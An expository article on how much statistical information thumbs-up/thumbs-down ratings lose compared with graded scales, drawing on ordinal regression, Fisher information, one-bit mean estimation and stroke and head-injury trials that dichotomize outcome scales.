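# How much information thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lose compared with graded feedback

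## What a thumb records and how loss is measured

Binary feedback is a rating with two possible values, such as thumbs up or thumbs down. Graded feedback is a number or a rating with three or more ordered levels, such as one to five stars. Social media platforms count likes and dislikes, film sites collect stars or marks out of ten, and companies that train language models ask people which of two answers they prefer and sometimes by how much. Binarizing here means reducing a graded judgment to two values, either when it is collected or afterwards. Doctors do this when they record a measurement as "responded" or "did not respond", and schools do it when they turn a test score into a pass or a fail. Binarizing makes feedback quick to give and easy to count, but it loses some of the information in the judgment. How much it loses depends on what someone wants to learn from the ratings.

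### From an opinion to a rating

Suppose a user finds a chatbot's answer fairly good, with correct facts but an explanation that drags. She would probably give it four out of five stars, but the chatbot offers only thumbs up and thumbs down, so she presses thumbs up. A second user who thinks the same answer is excellent and a third who finds it barely acceptable also press thumbs up, so the log contains three identical entries.

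Statisticians model a rating using a latent score, the unobserved strength of the rater's opinion, and thresholds, the latent scores at which the rater switches from one rating level to the next. A five-star scale has four thresholds, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has one. Greene and Hensher open their textbook *Modeling Ordered Choices* with film ratings, treating each rating as a censored version of the viewer's real preference. They note that five stars can mean anything from "general enjoyment to wild enthusiasm". The steps between levels also need not be equal, so moving from one star to two may take a much larger change of opinion than moving from three to four.

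People also rate inconsistently. Someone who gives a film four stars today may give it three next month. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, attribute this noise to hidden context that differs from one occasion to the next. The usual model therefore adds a random disturbance to a typical score *s*. The rater gives level *k* or lower whenever the disturbed score falls at or below the *k*-th threshold, *t*ₖ, which leads to the general formula of ordinal regression:

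P(rating ≤ *k*) = F(*t*ₖ − *s*)

Here F(*x*) is the probability that the disturbance is at most *x*. If the disturbance is normal, the model is an ordered probit; if it follows the similar logistic distribution, F(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the model is an ordered logit. The probability of a given level is the difference between two neighbouring values of the formula. Greene and Hensher trace the model from a 1957 paper by Aitchison and Silvey to McCullagh's 1980 version. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues apply it to training language models and point out that with two levels it reduces to ordinary binary classification with a single threshold. A thumb rating has two levels, so P(thumbs up) = 1 − F(*t* − *s*), where *t* is that threshold.

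In a made-up example of how the formula works, the noise is logistic, the four thresholds between star ratings are at −3, −1, 0 and 2, and the thumb's threshold is at 0, so a thumbs up corresponds to four stars or more. A fairly good answer has a score of 1, and a very good answer has a score of 3.

| Rating | Fairly good answer (score 1) | Very good answer (score 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 2% | under 1% |
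| 2 stars | 10% | 2% |
| 3 stars | 15% | 3% |
| 4 stars | 46% | 22% |
| 5 stars | 27% | 73% |
| Thumbs up | 73% | 95% |

A single thumb doesn't indicate how far a score lies above the threshold, but the share of thumbs up does, because ratings are noisy. If raters were perfectly consistent and agreed with one another, two answers above the threshold would both get 100% thumbs up, and nobody could tell them apart. With noise, the better answer gets a larger share.

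Recovering a score from such a share requires knowing the threshold, and thresholds differ between people. Greene and Hensher call the common assumption that everyone has the same thresholds "admittedly unrealistic". Greene (2013) also explains in *Models for Ordered Choices* that adding the same constant to the scores and the thresholds leaves every probability unchanged, as does stretching the whole scale, including the noise, and more careful modelling can't remove this limit. A generous user rating a mediocre answer can therefore give the same thumbs as a strict user rating a good one.

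### Levels, comparisons and who does the binarizing

Discussions of binary feedback often conflate three things. One is the number of rating levels, which may be two, five or a hundred.

Feedback formats also differ in whether the rater judges one item or compares two. "Which of these answers is better?" has two possible replies, like a thumb rating, but it measures the relative quality of two answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of such choices, the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores. A user's general leniency raises both scores equally, so it cancels out. Comparisons can also be graded. Afsharrad and colleagues use judgments such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and apply the ordinal formula to the difference in scores. Ratings and comparisons are closely related mathematically. In *The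 Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) model a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one, whose score is a threshold learned from the data. They regard ratings as quicker, often taking a single click, but more prone to inflation and to bunching at the top, where a recommender system most needs to tell items apart.

Either an analyst or the person giving the rating can binarize it. Greene describes a German household survey with 27,326 observations, in which people rated their satisfaction with their health from 0 to 10. The average was 6.78, and he defines a person as "healthy" if the rating is 7 or more. This cutoff on the reported scale is known, and an analyst can go back to the original answers. When a chatbot user presses a thumb, she binarizes her own opinion at a threshold that nobody else can see, and there is no graded answer to go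 back to.

### Mutual information

One way to measure the loss is in bits. Mutual information states how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, on average. For a latent score *S* and a rating *R* it is

I(*S*; *R*) = Σ P(*s*, *r*) log₂ [ P(*s*, *r*) / (P(*s*) P(*r*)) ]

with the sum running over all combinations of score and rating. It is zero when the rating is unrelated to the score. A rating can never carry more information than there is uncertainty about the rating itself, which for a thumb with a share *p* of thumbs up is

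H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A thumb rating carries an average of at most 1 bit of information, which it reaches when half of the thumbs are up. When 95% are up, the average is only 0.29 bits, because most of the ratings are easy to guess. The maximum for a five-level scale is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, which it reaches when people use all five levels equally often.

Noise pushes the information a rating carries below the ceiling. If half of all answers are good and half are bad, and users press the wrong button one time in five, the thumbs still split evenly, so the ceiling is 1 bit. But each thumb carries only 0.28 bits about whether the answer is good. Noise also lowers the figure for fine scales, whose extra levels may record little else.

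Nobody can observe a person's latent preference, so the information a rating carries about it cannot be computed directly from ratings. Kluver and colleagues instead estimate a minimum by having the same person rate the same item twice. If the two ratings are related only through an unchanged preference, the information they share cannot exceed the information that one rating carries about that preference. For a two-point film rating, they estimated a minimum of 0.42 bits.

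Their argument rests on the data-processing rule: if *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then *Z* carries no more information about *X* than *Y* does. An analyst who splits health scores into two groups at 7 can therefore lose information about people's health but cannot gain any.

Graded feedback may be less informative than binary feedback. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. Some participants estimated numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a person in a photograph. Others saw the questions in pairs and picked the one with the larger answer. The researchers then converted the numerical estimates into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive estimates was larger. Five of the tasks had known correct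 answers, and in all five the direct comparisons were wrong less often than the converted ones. The error rates for city distances were 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted ones, and for ages they were 13% and 17%.

Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare two things by first scoring each and then checking which score is higher. If so, the comparison has its own noise, and the data-processing rule does not apply to it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) attributes the mistake to assuming that scores and comparisons fluctuate in the same way. It is unclear how far this applies to thumbs. The experiments changed both the number of levels and the number of items judged at once, so they are not evidence that thumb ratings are less noisy than star ratings. They do show that the rule settles the matter only when an analyst converts graded ratings to binary ones,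 and that someone has to measure the noise in both formats when raters make the binary choice themselves.

### Fisher information and relative efficiency

Bits do not translate directly into numbers of ratings. A rating on a five-star scale can carry at most 2.3 times as many bits as a thumb can, but this does not mean that one such rating is worth 2.3 thumbs. Information from several ratings of the same item also overlaps, so their bits do not add up. To work out how many more ratings would be needed, statisticians use Fisher information.

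Fisher information measures how sensitive the probabilities of the possible ratings are to a small change in the latent score. Formally, it is the average of the square of d/d*s* log P(*r* | *s*), the rate at which the log-probability of the observed rating changes with the score. If a slightly better answer would get noticeably different ratings, each rating tells an analyst a lot about the score. For a thumb the formula comes to

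I(*s*) = f(*t* − *s*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

where f is the density of the noise and *p* the chance of a thumbs up. With logistic noise this simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Unlike bits, Fisher information does add up over independent ratings, and it sets a floor on error: no unbiased estimate of the score from *n* ratings can have a variance below 1/(*n* I). With many ratings, good estimates come close to that floor.

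Relative efficiency is the precision per rating of one kind of feedback divided by that of another. With large samples, it equals the ratio of their Fisher informations. A relative efficiency of 0.5 means that the first kind needs twice as many ratings as the second to reach the same precision. Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, use the same measure to compare yes-or-no signals with full measurements. For normal data, yes-or-no signals require at best about 1.57 times as many observations.

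In the example above, a thumb on the fairly good answer has a Fisher information of 0.197 and a star rating has 0.292, so the relative efficiency is 0.67. For the very good answer, the figures are 0.045 and 0.199, and the relative efficiency drops to 0.23. It drops, with the same scales and raters, because the very good answer is far above the thumb's threshold, where nearly everyone presses the same button, while the star scale has a threshold nearby at 2.

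A version of the data-processing rule also holds for Fisher information. *Lower Bounds for Learning Distributions under Communication Constraints via Fisher Information* (Barnes, Han and Özgür, 2019) uses the fact that compressing a measurement into a few bits never increases its Fisher information, whatever the method. The paper also gives a formula for how much information survives. Each exact opinion, if it were visible, would shift the estimate up or down by some amount. Once opinions are sorted into bins, each one shifts the estimate by the average amount for its bin. The surviving information is the average square of those bin averages, and the variation within each bin is lost. A thumb has only two bins, so it loses the difference between superb and barely acceptable, which both fall in the thumbs-up bin.

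### Sampling cost and bias cost

Collecting more ratings can make up for any loss that relative efficiency measures. Suppose a company knows the thresholds and wants to estimate the score of the fairly good answer with a standard error of 0.1. It needs about 340 star ratings or about 510 thumbs ratings, a difference of 170. A busy website may easily collect the extra ratings, especially if users are more willing to press a thumb than to pick stars.

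Other errors, called bias, come from the form of the rating, and collecting more ratings does not remove them. For example, say users give a thumbs up whenever their latent score for an answer is above 0, with no noise. Every user gives answer A a latent score of 1. For answer B, 70% of users have a latent score of 8 and the other 30% have a score of −1. B's average is 5.3, compared with 1 for A, yet A gets 100% thumbs up and B gets 70%. Anyone who uses the share of thumbs up to rank the answers by average opinion will wrongly put A first, and more ratings would only make that ranking look more certain.

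Econometricians have long made this distinction. Manski, in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, takes it from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who separated problems of statistical inference, which shrink as observations accumulate, from problems of identification, which would remain even with infinitely many observations of the same kind. Stronger assumptions can solve an identification problem if they are true. For instance, if the spread of opinion were the same for every answer, the share of thumbs up would rank answers correctly by their average score. In the example the spread differs between answers, and nobody could detect this from the thumbs alone.

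Adding levels to a rating scale does not automatically remove bias. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, studied surveys in which people rate their happiness on three ordered levels, for example "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. They found that researchers using the standard models cannot establish which of two groups is happier on average unless the spread of happiness is exactly equal in both.

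Whether there is a bias also depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know what share of users found an answer acceptable, thumbs measure that directly, and A is the better answer.

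## Estimating an average opinion from yes-or-no answers

Suppose every user of a chatbot could score its answers from 0 to 100. The company wants to know the average score, but it sees only a thumbs up from users whose score is above 50 and a thumbs down from the rest. Suppose also that the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the company knows this. Statisticians have worked out exactly how much information the company loses in this case by seeing thumbs instead of scores.

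### Inverting the approval share

Write μ for the unknown mean, σ for the standard deviation and *t* for the threshold. The mean then lies *x* = (μ − *t*)/σ standard deviations above the threshold, and the expected share of thumbs up is

*p* = Φ(*x*)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Every share corresponds to exactly one distance *x*, so the company can run the formula backwards:

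estimated mean = *t* + σ Φ⁻¹(observed share)

If 69% of users press thumbs up, the mean is about half a standard deviation above the threshold, at 55, because Φ⁻¹(0.69) is about 0.5.

The precision of this estimate follows in two steps. With *n* independent ratings, the observed share has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. An error in the share then becomes an error in the mean. When the mean rises by one point, the share rises by φ(*x*)/σ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve, so going backwards multiplies any small error by σ/φ(*x*). For large *n* this gives

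variance of the estimated mean = σ² *p*(1 − *p*) / [*n* φ(*x*)²]

If the company could see the exact scores, their average would have a variance of σ²/*n*. Dividing the second variance by the first gives the relative efficiency of a thumb:

φ(*x*)² / [*p*(1 − *p*)]

For other distributions the formula is f(*x*)² / [F(*x*)(1 − F(*x*))], where the density f and cumulative distribution function F replace φ and Φ. In the example, this formula gives 0.58. A thousand thumbs give the mean with a standard error of 0.42 points, compared with 0.32 points for a thousand exact scores. The company would need about 1,720 thumbs to match the precision of the exact scores.

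The efficiency is highest when the threshold is at the mean and half of the thumbs are up. In that case, φ(0)² = 1/(2π) and *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4, so the efficiency is 2/π, or about 64%, and the company needs π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many ratings. The bin averages from the previous section give the same number. Users above the mean are on average √(2/π), or 0.80, standard deviations above it, and users below it are on average equally far below. A thumb therefore replaces every opinion with +0.80 or −0.80, and 0.80² = 0.64. Kipnis and Duchi point out that the median of the exact scores has the same efficiency.

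The 64% figure applies to normally distributed scores. With logistic scores, which the usual models of ordered categories assume, a thumb retains up to 75% of the information. Kumar and Vatedka (2025), in *One-Bit Distributed Mean Estimation with Unknown Variance*, also consider the hyperbolic secant distribution, a bell shape with a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. With that distribution, yes-or-no answers split at the centre are exactly as precise as the plain average of the full scores. With the Laplace distribution, which has an even sharper peak, the formula gives them twice the precision of the plain average. In both cases the exact scores contain at least as much information as the yes-or-no answers, but a plain average wastes some of that information by giving too much weight to extreme scores.

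### Lopsided ratings

Users who are mostly satisfied press thumbs up most of the time, and the efficiency falls.

| Thumbs up | Distance of the mean from the threshold | Relative efficiency | Thumbs needed to match 1,000 exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 64% | 1,570 |
| 70% | 0.52σ | 58% | 1,740 |
| 80% | 0.84σ | 49% | 2,040 |
| 90% | 1.28σ | 34% | 2,920 |
| 95% | 1.64σ | 22% | 4,470 |
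| 99% | 2.33σ | 7% | 13,900 |

When nearly all ratings are thumbs-up, the share of thumbs-up varies less from sample to sample, but it also responds much less to a change in opinion. Suppose the company improves its chatbot and the mean score rises by one point. If 50% of ratings were thumbs-up before, the share rises to 54%, an increase of 2.5 standard errors with 1,000 ratings. If 99% were thumbs-up, it rises to 99.2%, an increase of less than one standard error.

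The inverted formula can also fail when the sample is small. If the true thumbs-up share is 99%, there is a 37% chance that 100 ratings will include no thumbs down. The formula then gives an infinite mean, and the company can conclude only that the true mean is well above 50.

### Adding levels

The bin averages also give the efficiency of a star scale. With scores measured in standard deviations from the mean, the efficiency is the sum of *P*ᵢ*m*ᵢ² over the bins, where *P*ᵢ is the share of users in bin *i* and *m*ᵢ is their average score. Since the total variance is 1, this sum equals 1 minus the variance within the bins, so the best thresholds are those that minimize that variance.

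Engineers and statisticians met this problem separately. Cox (1957) asked how to condense observations into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible, and gave recommendations for normal data. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, wanted to transmit a signal using a limited number of levels with the smallest squared error. He showed that each threshold should lie midway between the averages of the two bins it separates, and calculated the remaining error on an IBM 709 computer. Eubank (1982), in *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation*, showed that Cox's problem also comes down to minimizing the variance within groups, so both have the same solution. Subtracting Max's errors from 1 gives the efficiencies:

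| Levels | Share of users at each level | Relative efficiency | Ratings needed to match 1,000 exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50, 50% | 64% | 1,570 |
| 3 | 27, 46, 27% | 81% | 1,230 |
| 4 | 16, 34, 34, 16% | 88% | 1,130 |
| 5 | 11, 24, 30, 24, 11% | 92% | 1,090 |
| 6 | 7, 18, 25, 25, 18, 7% | 94% | 1,060 |

Adding a third rating level recovers almost half of the information lost with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while the sixth level adds only two percentage points. Once there are many levels, doubling their number cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter. Radio astronomers also have to choose how many levels to use when they digitize telescope signals. Weisstein's *Quantization Efficiency* lists the fractions of the signal-to-noise ratio preserved with two, three and four levels as 0.64, 0.81 and 0.88, and notes that the Very Large Array in New Mexico uses three levels.

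These figures assume that the thresholds are centred on the mean, which makes thumbs look better than they often are. If a thumb's threshold is at the middle of the best five-level scale from the table, and opinion improves until 95% of thumbs are up, about 66% of users give five stars, 24% give four and 10% give three or fewer. The efficiency of stars drops from 92% to 68%, and that of thumbs from 64% to 22%. A star rating is then as informative as about three thumbs, compared with 1.4 when opinion was centred.

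### Moving the threshold

The company could ask a different yes-or-no question instead of adding levels. Kipnis and Duchi distinguish three settings by what each yes-or-no message may depend on.

In the first setting, all *n* people pool their exact scores before sending *n* bits in total. They can calculate the average and send it as a binary number. Each extra bit halves the rounding error, so ten bits give an average between 0 and 100 to within a tenth of a point. With many people, the rounding error is negligible next to the sampling error, and the loss disappears. A thousand thumbs ratings therefore provide more than enough bits to send an average. They lose information because each user reduces their opinion to one bit before anyone combines it with the others.

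In the second setting, which is adaptive, people answer one after another, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. For normal data, the best method needs π/2 times as many ratings as graded feedback would, wherever the mean is. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) describes a simple rule that achieves this ratio. The company starts at any threshold, raises it after each yes and lowers it after each no, in steps that gradually shrink. The estimate is the average of all the thresholds used. The paper also proves that no adaptive method can do better in the long run, because a single bit about a normal score has a Fisher information of at most 2/(πσ²), whatever the question.

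Kipnis and Duchi showed that adjusting the threshold once is enough, so the company doesn't have to adjust it after every answer. A first group answers at a guessed threshold, the company inverts their approval share to estimate the mean, and everyone else answers at that estimate. The first group has to be large in absolute terms but a small part of the total; in their simulations it was the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 users, the first group would be 100. Even if the guess is poor and 90% of them say yes, their answers give an estimate of the mean with a standard error of 0.17σ. A threshold 0.17σ from the mean still has an efficiency of 63%, because efficiency changes very little near its peak.

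In the third setting, the company has to fix all its questions in advance. It can give different users different thresholds, and the efficiency is then the average of the efficiencies at those thresholds. This average reaches 64% only if every threshold is at the mean, which the company doesn't know. Suppose it spreads the thresholds evenly from 20 to 80, a range of six standard deviations. The efficiency is about 30% if the mean turns out to be 50, and about 15% if it is 80. Putting every threshold at 50 would give 64% in the first case but 1.5% in the second, so spreading them protects against a mean far from 50.

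Kipnis and Duchi prove a more general limit for fixed questions. If each question asks whether the score falls in one of at most *K* intervals, fixed questions can match the best adaptive efficiency for at most 2*K* values of the mean. Kumar and Vatedka object that the proof relies on restrictive assumptions, which more elaborate questions can violate. Without those assumptions, they prove a gap between fixed and adaptive questions when the spread is also unknown. Fixed questions need at least 12% more answers for the hyperbolic secant distribution, but the bound is too weak to show a gap for the normal distribution. The objection doesn't matter for ordinary thresholds, because the averaging argument already shows that fixed thresholds cannot be fully efficient at every mean.

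Moving a threshold is easy when the question contains a number. Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, give the example of a seller who offers an item at some price and learns only whether the buyer's limit is above it. The seller can offer the next buyer a different price. A chatbot company has less control over its threshold. If nearly everyone says yes to "Was this answer good?", it could ask "Was this answer excellent?" instead. That would bring the share of yes answers closer to 50%, but the company wouldn't know how many points apart the two thresholds are.

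### Why disagreement helps

A company can use thumbs to distinguish two average opinions on the same side of a fixed threshold only if individual ratings vary. Suppose the mean is still 55, the threshold is still 50, and the company collects 1,000 ratings. If the standard deviation is 1 point, almost certainly every thumb is up and the company can't estimate how far the mean is from the threshold. If it is 3 points, about 5% of the thumbs are down, and the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.20 points. At 10 points, the standard error rises to 0.42. The formula gives the smallest error when the standard deviation is a little under two-thirds of the distance between the mean and the threshold. With exact scores, more variation always makes the mean harder to estimate.

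For this calculation, the variation can come from lasting differences between users or from moods that change by the hour, as long as the ratings are independent. If an outage annoys everyone on the same day, their scores shift together and the shift doesn't average out. Engineers can also add the variation themselves. Kumar and Vatedka describe a 2025 scheme by Vardhan and Mazumdar in which each device adds random noise to its number before reducing it to one bit.

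Noise is unnecessary when each question can depend on the earlier answers. In their 2017 paper, Kipnis and Duchi note that when the variance goes to zero, the problem becomes one of bisection. On a 100-point scale, the first question is whether the score is above 50, the second is whether it is above 25 or 75, depending on the first answer, and so on. Seven questions narrow the range to less than one point.

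### A higher average or a narrower spread

If the company doesn't know the standard deviation σ, it can learn only the ratio (μ − *t*)/σ from an approval share. For example, a share of 69% fits a mean of 55 with a standard deviation of 10 just as well as a mean of 60 with a standard deviation of 20.

Changes over time are just as ambiguous, which can bias estimates of how much the average opinion changed. Suppose an update raises the share from 69% to 84%. The mean may have risen from 55 to 60 while the standard deviation stayed at 10, or the mean may have stayed at 55 while the standard deviation fell from 10 to 5. In the second case, the update made the answers more consistent but no better on average.

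A second threshold resolves the ambiguity if the scores are normal. Kumar and Vatedka split the users into two groups and ask each group about a different threshold, *t*₁ or *t*₂. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the values of Φ⁻¹ for the shares of users below each threshold. Then

σ = (*t*₁ − *t*₂) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

μ = (*a*₁*t*₂ − *a*₂*t*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

If 31% of users are below 50 and 69% are below 60, *a*₁ is −0.5 and *a*₂ is 0.5, so the standard deviation is 10 and the mean is 55. A mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20 would also put 31% of users below 50, but only 50% below 60. A three-level rating has two thresholds, so it allows the same calculation if the company knows where the thresholds are.

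Kumar and Vatedka then add one adjustment, using a small part of the sample to estimate the mean and the spread, and setting the threshold for everyone else at the estimated mean. With normal scores, this again requires π/2 times as many ratings as exact scores would. Not knowing the spread therefore doesn't increase the number of ratings needed in large samples, because half of the answers are yes when the threshold is at the mean, whatever the spread is.

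### When the shape is unknown

All of these estimates assume that users' scores follow a bell curve. Suppose that 69% of users give the chatbot 52 and the other 31% give it about 30. The standard deviation is 10 and 69% of the thumbs are up, so the inverted formula returns 55 as before. The true mean is about 45, which is below the threshold, and collecting more thumbs won't correct the error.

Varying the threshold can remove the assumption. For a score between 0 and 100, the mean equals the area under the curve showing the share of users above each threshold. So if the company picks a random threshold between 0 and 100 for each user, 100 times the share of yes answers is an unbiased estimate of the mean for any distribution. This is a form of stochastic rounding. *Nearly Optimal Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with 1-Bit Feedback* (2026) builds on the same identity to find the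 best of several options. But most random thresholds are far from where opinions lie, and those answers are wasted. With a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, the method needs about 25 times as many ratings as exact scores would.

Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, found a method that needs far fewer answers. They assume only that the mean lies between −λ and λ and that the standard deviation is at most σ, with both limits known. Their method first runs a noisy version of bisection to find a window a few standard deviations wide that very probably contains the mean. It then divides the scale around this window into regions that double in width as they get further away. It estimates how much each region contributes to the mean by asking random questions within it, and ignores regions so remote that they can hardly affect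 the result.

To get within ε of the mean with a given confidence, the method needs a number of answers proportional to σ²/ε², as with exact scores, apart from logarithmic factors. Finding the window adds a number of questions proportional to log(λ/σ), so doubling the range of possible means adds only a fixed number.

Lau and Scarlett's 2026 paper on general tail regimes removed the unnecessary logarithmic factors and proved that one logarithmic factor is unavoidable. If the company knows only a limit on the variance, yes-or-no answers need more ratings than exact scores by a factor that grows with log(σ/ε). This is because a few extreme opinions can shift the mean, and they could be at any of about log(σ/ε) different distances from it. A question aimed at one distance misses opinions at the others, and a broad question picks up too much noise. The factor disappears if extreme opinions are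 somewhat rarer, for instance if the average cubed distance from the mean has a known limit. These results describe how the number of ratings grows but leave out constant multipliers, so a company can't use them to calculate a figure like 1.57.

The same paper shows that simple questions fixed in advance require far more answers when the shape is unknown. If each question asks only whether the score is in a single interval, the number of answers must grow in proportion to λσ/ε², because the company must ask enough questions in every place where the mean might be. A few months later, Lau and Scarlett (2026) showed in *Non-Adaptive 1-Bit Mean Estimation* that fixed questions can match the adaptive rate if each one covers many separate intervals. Miao, and Hu and Zhong, reached the same conclusion independently. With at most *s* intervals per question, the number of extra answers falls to the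 order of λσ/(*s*ε²). A sensor can easily report whether a reading is in any of a dozen separate ranges, such as 10 to 12 or 30 to 32, but few people could answer such a question about their opinion of a chatbot.

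## Clinical trials and school tests that cut a graded result in two

Medical researchers often record a patient's recovery on a graded scale and later reduce it to two categories, so they can analyse the same patients both ways and compare the results. School systems also hold full test scores, even when they publish only the share of pupils who pass.

### One odds ratio for the whole scale

Many stroke trials use the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). Researchers often count levels 0 to 2 as "independent" and levels 3 to 6 as "dead or dependent", and compare the share of independent patients in the treated and untreated groups. This comparison does not count an improvement from 4 to 3, or from 1 to 0.

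Trials that keep all the levels usually use the proportional-odds model. This is the ordered logit from the first section, with the added assumption that treatment shifts every patient's latent score by the same amount. The shift multiplies the odds of doing better than any given level by the same number, called the common odds ratio. Suppose 20% of untreated patients reach level 0 or 1, and 40% reach level 2 or better. With a common odds ratio of 1.5, these shares rise to 27% and 50% among treated patients. Researchers estimate the ratio from all the thresholds together.

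In 1993 the statistician John Whitehead published a formula for the number of patients such a trial needs. Julious, Campbell and colleagues (2000), in *Sample sizes for cancer trials*, give it for two groups of equal size:

*N* = 12 (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / [(log OR)² (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ³)]

Here *N* is the total number of patients, OR is the odds ratio the trial should be able to detect, and *p*ᵢ is the share of patients expected at level *i*, averaged over the two groups. The two *z* values depend on the error rates the researchers accept. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

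The cubes in the formula come from ties. The formula builds on the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all patients from worst to best and compares the ranks of the two groups. If no two patients had the same result, their ranks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, would have a variance of 1/12. Patients at the same level all receive the average rank for that level, which removes the variance within it. A level with a share *p* of the patients covers a stretch of length *p*, so the variance within it would have been *p*²/12, or *p*³/12 when weighted by its share of patients. Subtracting this amount for every level leaves a variance of (1 − Σ *p*ᵢ³)/12.

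For an odds ratio of 1.5 and the error rates above, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Share of patients at each level | 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ³ | Patients needed | Compared with five equal levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% at each of five levels | 0.96 | 597 | 1 |
| 33% at each of three levels | 0.89 | 645 | 1.08 |
| 50, 50% | 0.75 | 764 | 1.28 |
| 80, 20% | 0.48 | 1,194 | 2.0 |
| 90, 10% | 0.27 | 2,122 | 3.6 |

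With very many levels the factor approaches 1, so an even two-way split keeps 75% of the information, as it did for logistic scores in the previous section. An uneven split keeps much less because the largest share dominates the sum of cubes. In a 90/10 split, that share alone contributes 0.9³, or about 0.73. Dividing the largest group therefore gives the largest reduction in the number of patients needed.

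Julious and colleagues illustrate this with lung cancer patients who filled in an anxiety questionnaire. About 27% scored as "non-cases" and the other 73% as "cases". A trial meant to raise the share of non-cases to 40% would need 414 patients if it recorded only those two categories. Separating the 8% of patients with normal scores from the borderline ones reduces this to 400. Also dividing the cases into moderate and severe reduces it to 310, and using fifteen levels reduces it to 282. *Update on the Preventive Antibiotics in Stroke Study (PASS)* describes a similar reduction in an actual trial, where switching to the full Rankin scale cut the planned sample from 3,200 to 2,550.

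These calculations assume that the recorded levels are correct. *Quantification of Errors in Ordinal Outcome Scales Using Shannon Entropy* points out that Whitehead's basic formula has no term for patients whom assessors put at the wrong level. If assessors could barely tell a 2 from a 3, the extra levels would add less information than the formula implies. But there is some evidence that the extra levels carry real information. In *Ordinal vs dichotomous analyses of modified Rankin Scale*, Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2018) followed 1,607 stroke patients. The full scale, recorded after three months, was more closely related to later disability, the cost of care and death within five years than either of the two usual splits.

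### Analysing the same patients twice

In 2007, Bath, Gray and colleagues in the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials collaboration tested the two approaches on existing trials in *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials*. They gathered 47 trials with 54,173 patients, which gave 55 comparisons between a treatment and a control group. They chose trials of treatments with evidence of benefit or harm, so there was usually a real effect to find. They ran 16 statistical tests on each comparison and ranked the tests by the strength of their results.

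Ordinal logistic regression, which fits the proportional-odds model, came first with an average rank of 6.1, while the best of the three two-way splits averaged 8.9. Ordinal regression found a statistically significant effect in 25.9% of the comparisons, while a split between excellent outcomes and all others found one in 9.3%. This difference doesn't seem to come from false positives, because the ordinal tests did not produce too many significant results on 1,000 artificial data sets with no treatment effect.

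Where to split the scale also mattered. A European trial of alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, found no significant effect when it compared levels 0 and 1 with the rest. Counting level 2 as a good outcome too made the result significant. Bath and colleagues note that stroke researchers did not agree on where to divide the scale, which makes it possible to choose a split after seeing the data.

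For the IMPACT project, McHugh, Butcher and colleagues (2010) simulated brain injury trials in *A simulation study evaluating approaches to the analysis of ordinal outcome data*, using patient records from eight earlier trials and three observational studies. They compared the usual split with the proportional-odds model and the sliding dichotomy, which also gives each patient a two-way result but sets the threshold according to the patient's prognosis. A patient with a mild injury must make a good recovery to count as a success, while one with a very severe injury only has to survive. The sliding dichotomy allowed samples up to 40% smaller than the usual split, and the proportional-odds model reduced them slightly further.

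Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011), in *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, then tried both methods on CRASH, a real trial that gave corticosteroids or a placebo to people with head injuries. The organisers had stopped enrolling patients in 2004, when 21.1% of the patients given corticosteroids had died within two weeks, compared with 17.9% of those given a placebo. Researchers recorded how 9,554 patients were doing six months after their injuries, using the Glasgow Outcome Scale, which runs from death to good recovery. An odds ratio above 1 means that treated patients did worse.

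| Analysis | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Good recovery or not | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.23) | 0.024 |
| Favourable or unfavourable, the usual split | 1.09 (0.98 to 1.21) | 0.096 |
| Alive or dead | 1.27 (1.13 to 1.43) | below 0.0001 |
| Four levels, proportional odds | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) | 0.0007 |
| Sliding dichotomy | 1.19 (1.08 to 1.30) | 0.0002 |

Even with more than 9,000 patients, the usual split did not show a statistically significant harm, though every other analysis did. Roozenbeek and colleagues say the ordinal analyses have at least twice the "information density". But that figure compares the analyses on each estimate divided by its standard error, so it also reflects the larger effects that the ordinal analyses happened to find. Judging by the widths of the confidence intervals, the usual split would need very roughly 1.6 times as many patients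 to be as precise as the proportional-odds analysis.

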